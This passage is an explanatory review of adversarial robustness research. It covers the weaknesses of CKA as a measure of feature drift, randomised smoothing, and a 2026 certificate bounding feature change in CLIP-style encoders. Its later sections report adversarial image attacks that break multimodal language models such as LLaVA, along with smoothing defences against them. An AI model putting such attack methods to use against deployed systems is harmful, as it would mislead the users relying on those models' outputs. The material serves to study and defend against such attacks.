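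Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce whatever pattern of similarities between layers they chose, including one shaped like a Christmas tree. The network's accuracy was 85.9% before this training and between 85.3% and 85.7% afterwards. In another test, the early layers of a trained network and an untrained one had fairly high CKA, though their filters looked completely different. Davari and colleagues recommend using CKA together with other measures rather than abandoning it.

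When judging a defence, a high score that hides an error matters more. Suppose a network has two features. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the background, and the second is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so the network classifies by the sign of the second. Take four images, one for each combination of background and animal. An attack that sets the second feature to zero everywhere removes all the information about the class, but CKA falls only to 0.99995, because the background accounts for nearly all the variation. Cianfarani and colleagues mention earlier evidence that CKA can miss the removal of small components that strongly affect accuracy, but say this doesn't affect how they use the score.

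An attack that reverses the sign of the second feature makes every prediction wrong but leaves CKA at exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues designed the score to ignore rotations and reflections because two separately trained networks can store the same information in different directions. That makes sense when each network has its own final layer fitted to those directions. But a clean image and its attacked copy pass through the same final layer, so a reflection can change the prediction.

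*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) follows the advice to use several measures and reports both CKA and Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of features remain after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. It would also miss the reversed feature, because a reflection aligns the two sets perfectly. Normalised displacement would detect the change but would be only 0.10, because each image moves by 2 and the median distance between clean images is 20. The $\ell_\infty$-trained digit classifiers had a larger displacement, 0.133, under their own attack and lost only 17 points of accuracy.

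## Feature-space smoothing: a proven bound on feature change

Every measurement of feature drift so far depends on the attack, because a stronger search might move the features further. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far any perturbation of a given size can turn a network's feature vector, whatever method the attacker uses. The limit covers only very small perturbations, and it guarantees the right answer only if we know how the later layers use the features.

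### Randomised smoothing

The proof builds on randomised smoothing, which gives any classifier some provable robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(x+\eta) = c), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

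Here $f$ is the original classifier and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies in each class can't change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If the true class gets a share $p$ of the clean image's noisy copies, then after a shift of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ it still gets at least

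$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the network classifies 95% of the noisy copies as "clock". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 cannot lower that share below $\Phi(1.145)$, or 87.4%. "Clock" remains the majority label for any budget below 0.82. A change of length 0.82, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 photograph, alters each value by about half a level out of 255.

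Nobody can compute the exact share for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to estimate a lower confidence bound on it, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At a radius of 0.5, their best ResNet-50 was provably correct on 49% of images, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, raised the 49% to 56% by training on attacks against the smoothed classifier.

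### From class shares to feature vectors

The same argument works for the average of any quantity that stays between 0 and 1, as Salman and colleagues showed. Xia and colleagues apply it to feature similarity. Their encoder $f$ turns an image into a feature vector of length 1. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Xia and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the noise:

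$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\cos\left(f(x+\eta), f(x)\right)\right]\right)$$

The smoothed encoder $\hat{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta[f(x+\eta)]$ outputs the average feature vector of the noisy copies. The theorem applies to every attacked image $x'$ within an $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of the clean image $x$:

$$\cos\left(\hat{f}(x'), f(x)\right) \ge 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}(x)) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

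It requires $\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}(x))$ to be greater than $\epsilon/\sigma$, which keeps the bound positive. It assumes nothing about the encoder's architecture.

If the average similarity under noise is 0.9, $\hat{S}$ is 0.95. The calculation is then the same as for the clock. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.25, $\hat{S}$ falls to 0.874 at worst, which guarantees a similarity of 0.75. The table compares this encoder with one whose features are less steady.

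| Attacker's budget | Guaranteed similarity, 0.9 under noise | Guaranteed similarity, 0.6 under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | no guarantee |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | no guarantee |

The guarantee is below 1 even without an attack, because the theorem compares smoothed features with the original encoder's noise-free features.

Most encoders are closer to the last column. Xia and colleagues therefore add a "Gaussian Smoothness Booster", a denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it, and leave the encoder unchanged. They train the denoiser to match clean pixels and clean features, much as Liao and colleagues trained theirs to match features. But this denoiser only has to remove random noise, which the attacker doesn't control. If it removes the noise poorly, $\hat{S}$ falls and the certified radius shrinks.

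### Certified similarity and similarity under attack

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders that match images with text (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP) on ImageNet photographs from 50 classes. They counted an image as protected if its feature similarity stayed above 0.5. The attack in the table is APGD, the form of PGD used in AutoAttack, with an $\ell_2$ budget. It had full access to the encoder and booster, and minimised the similarity directly. All results use $\sigma = 0.5$.

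| | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius, no booster | 0.101 | 0.134 | 0.009 |
| Average certified radius, with booster | 0.455 | 0.514 | 0.363 |
| Provably protected at 0.25 | 94.3% | 98.1% | 74.0% |
| Provably protected at 0.5 | 37.2% | 56.4% | 22.0% |
| Provably protected at 0.75 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Protected under attack at 0.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.2% |
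| Protected under attack at 4 | 58.2% | 45.8% | 5.0% |
| Protected under attack at 8 | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

At a budget of 0.5, the true share for CLIP could be between 37.2% and 100%. The proof may understate this share, or the attack may be too weak to find every failure. Attack strength matters at larger budgets. At a budget of 8, 79.8% of CLIP's images stayed protected under ordinary PGD, but only 5.4% did under APGD.

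The certified figures may also be slightly too high. Xia and colleagues estimate $\hat{S}$ from 10,000 noisy copies, but describe a lower confidence bound only for the class-based method they compare with. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, would lower an estimate of 0.95 to 0.931 at 99.9% confidence. The radius for a similarity of 0.5 would then shrink from 0.49 to 0.41.

### What similar features imply for the prediction

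The predicted class can change even when the clean and attacked features have a similarity of 0.5. Suppose the last step picks the class whose prototype, a unit vector, is most similar to the features. The "clock" prototype is (1, 0), the "heater" prototype is (0, 1), and the clean features are (1, 0). If an attack changes the features to (0.50, 0.87), their similarity to the clean features is still 0.5, so the image counts as protected, but the prediction changes from "clock" to "heater".

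For this kind of classifier, Xia and colleagues derive the similarity needed to rule out a change from class $y$ to class $k$:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{a_y - a_k}{D}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_y$ and $a_k$ are the clean features' similarities to the two prototypes, and $D$ is the distance between the prototypes. In the example, $D$ is 1.41 and the threshold is 0.71. An encoder with an average similarity of 0.9 under noise could guarantee that the prediction doesn't change up to a budget of 0.30, so a correct clean prediction would stay correct.

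The next table compares this approach with ordinary randomised smoothing, which certifies the class directly. Both use the same boosted encoders. The last three columns give the percentage of images certified with the correct class.

| Encoder and certificate | Clean accuracy | Budget 0 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, features | 95.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, class | 95.6 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 53.0 |
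| SigLIP 2, features | 97.7 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| SigLIP 2, class | 97.6 | 91.3 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| EVA-CLIP, features | 96.6 | 86.4 | 71.3 | 57.3 |
| EVA-CLIP, class | 96.4 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 54.5 |

The two certificates perform about equally well, so someone who needs only the class gains little from bounding the features first. A feature certificate is more useful when several tasks share an encoder. The drop from clean accuracy to accuracy at a budget of 0 suggests that the noise itself lowers accuracy by six to ten points.

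CLIP's average certified radius was 0.82 for the class and 0.455 for the features. Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to features drifting without crossing a decision boundary. But the formula gives a larger radius than the feature certificate only if the threshold is below 0.5, and with 50 prototypes at right angles the threshold can't go below about 0.70. A more likely reason is the extra layer they trained to turn features into a prediction vector, because that vector may respond less to noise than the features do.

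Certification was much harder when CLIP matched photographs with captions without a trained layer. For example, if a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.28 to a rival, and the two captions' vectors are 0.63 apart, the threshold is 0.9995. With $\sigma = 0.25$, CLIP found the right caption for 56.1% of clean photographs. The certified figure was 45.2% at a budget of 0 and 10.8% at a budget of 0.25.

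Xia and colleagues also report classification accuracy under APGD. At a budget of 16, an average change of about 10 levels per colour value, only 0.6% of CLIP's images kept a feature similarity above 0.5, yet accuracy was 86.2%, almost the same as at a budget of 0.5. This is weak evidence that large feature changes can be harmless, because the attack pushed features away from their clean values without aiming for another class. A proper test would attack the smoothed classifier's prediction. Salman and colleagues do this by averaging the class probabilities over the noise before computing the loss. Cohen and colleagues found that averaging the losses instead, which searches for images that fool the original network under noise, worked poorly.

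### Tests on multimodal language models

Xia and colleagues also smoothed the image encoders of two language models that accept images, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. They compared the results with those of FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained encoders. The table shows LLaVA's results on 500 ImageNet photographs from ten classes under FOA, a targeted attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255.

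| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Feature similarity | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 0.437 | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Original, smoothed | 92.4% | 0.600 | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| FARE | 93.4% | 0.521 | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| FARE, smoothed | 93.4% | 0.681 | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.2% | 0.626 | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 88.2% | 0.714 | 58.8% | 0.8% |

Smoothing improved both similarity and accuracy for every encoder, but similarity is a poor predictor of accuracy across encoders. TeCoA's features stayed closer to their clean values than those of the smoothed original encoder, but its accuracy was 58 points lower. Among the three smoothed encoders, the order by similarity is the reverse of the order by accuracy. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training moves an encoder's features away from those the language model was trained to use. TeCoA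 may also give unrelated photographs more similar features, in which case a similarity of 0.626 would represent a larger relative change. Measuring the average similarity between different clean photographs would help test this.

The certificate doesn't cover any of these results. On a 224×224 image, a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 24, about ninety times CLIP's average certified radius at the same noise level. Xia and colleagues gave the attackers access to the defence but kept the attacks' original settings, which may not suit a system that averages over noise. Doubling the budget to 32/255 lowered the smoothed original's accuracy to 35.2% and raised the attack's success rate to 24.2%.

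The loss in performance on clean images was small here. LLaVA's accuracy on science questions about images stayed at 54%, and OpenFlamingo's captioning accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. Averaging eight noisy copies took 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 seconds for one copy and 4.04 for 64. At that rate, the 10,000 copies used for a certificate would take more than nine minutes.

A bound on the encoder wouldn't guarantee a correct caption, even within the certified radius. A language model generates its answer word by word, and nobody has a formula like the prototype threshold for how much the features can change before that answer becomes wrong. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole process, from combining image and text to generating the answer, is still challenging.

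### Other certificates on representations

Proven bounds on feature change existed before this paper. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, bound the change in outputs such as images or sets, using a distance the user chooses. Their method returns approximately the centre of the smallest ball that contains half of the noisy outputs, so a few extreme outputs have little effect. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average unit-length feature vectors, as Xia and colleagues do. They prove that the average moves by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ times the change in the image, then divide the distance to the nearest class boundary by that rate to get a certified radius. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also uses a smoothed encoder to certify classifications.

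Another approach builds the limit on feature change into the network, so it needs no noisy copies. *LipSim* (2023) uses a feature extractor whose output can't move further than its input, and certifies its judgements about which of two images looks more like a third. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) trains an encoder with a limited Lipschitz constant for a classifier based on class prototypes.

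### Closeness and meaning

The certificate in *Feature-Space Smoothing* guarantees only that features stay close to those of the clean image. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has an $\hat{S}$ of 1 and an unlimited certified radius, though its features contain no information. If an encoder represents a clean photograph of a clock as a heater, the certificate guarantees only closeness to those wrong features. The certificate can rule out a close copy of another image's features, as in the attack by Sabour and colleagues, but only within the certified radius and only if the other image's features are less similar to the clean features than the bound allows.

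Two other papers from 2026 certify something easier to interpret. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which words to draw on. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the language model GPT-2 as detecting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's most-attended word would stay the same under any tiny change to the model's numerical input. At the smallest limit on the size of the change, they could prove this for all 60 test sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other. Inspecting the heads on unaltered sentences doesn't reveal this difference.

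In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify robustness to changes described in words. They use text prompts to define a direction in feature space, such as "triangular", and calculate exactly where the prediction changes along it. In one example, the prediction for a picture of a gyoza dumpling remains "gyoza" until the change is 77% complete, then becomes "samosa". People can understand this certificate, but it covers a path through feature space that photographs of increasingly triangular dumplings may not follow. It also doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the features by changing pixels.
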